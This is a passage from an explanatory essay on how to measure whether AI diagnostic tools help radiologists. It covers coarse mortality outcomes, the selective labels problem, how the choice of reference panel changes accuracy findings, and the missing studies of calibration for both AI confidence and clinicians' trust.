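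Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patients' mortality, while the time per diagnosis stayed stable and the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The unchanged mortality is some reassurance that the AI did no serious harm. But deaths have many causes, so mortality is a coarse measure of whether radiologists accepted the right flags. The analysis also concerns the AI's yes-or-no predictions, so it provides little evidence of how radiologists would respond to a displayed percentage.

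Medical records often don't show whether a patient had a condition, because doctors don't test everyone. Agarwal and colleagues note that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that when one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose scans already look suspicious. A condition that both the AI and the radiologist missed may never enter the records. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

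A panel of experts can judge every case, but the choice of panel can change the results. When Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the consensus of the participants who had seen clinical histories, instead of their five chest specialists, the AI outperformed 43% of the radiologists rather than 78%. Showing radiologists the AI's numbers now appeared to increase their average error slightly, by 0.008. The specialists are probably the better standard, because the participants' consensus includes their shared mistakes.

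Some studies collect judgments in a way that is closer to ordinary practice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses seven case studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI and then made a final decision. This sequence shows who changed a wrong answer to a right one and who did the reverse. But people may also correct themselves when they look at a case again, so not all the changes can be attributed to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for the part of their experiment in which radiologists assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it.

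No one appears to have published both the calibration of a deployed AI system's displayed confidence and the calibration of its users' trust. To measure both, a hospital would have to record the AI's score and, before anyone knew the outcome, ask clinicians how likely the AI's answer was to be right. It would then have to test a random sample of patients, including some whom neither the AI nor the clinician suspected of being ill. A weather service could run a similar study much more cheaply, because everyone can see whether it rained, regardless of how they acted on the forecast.
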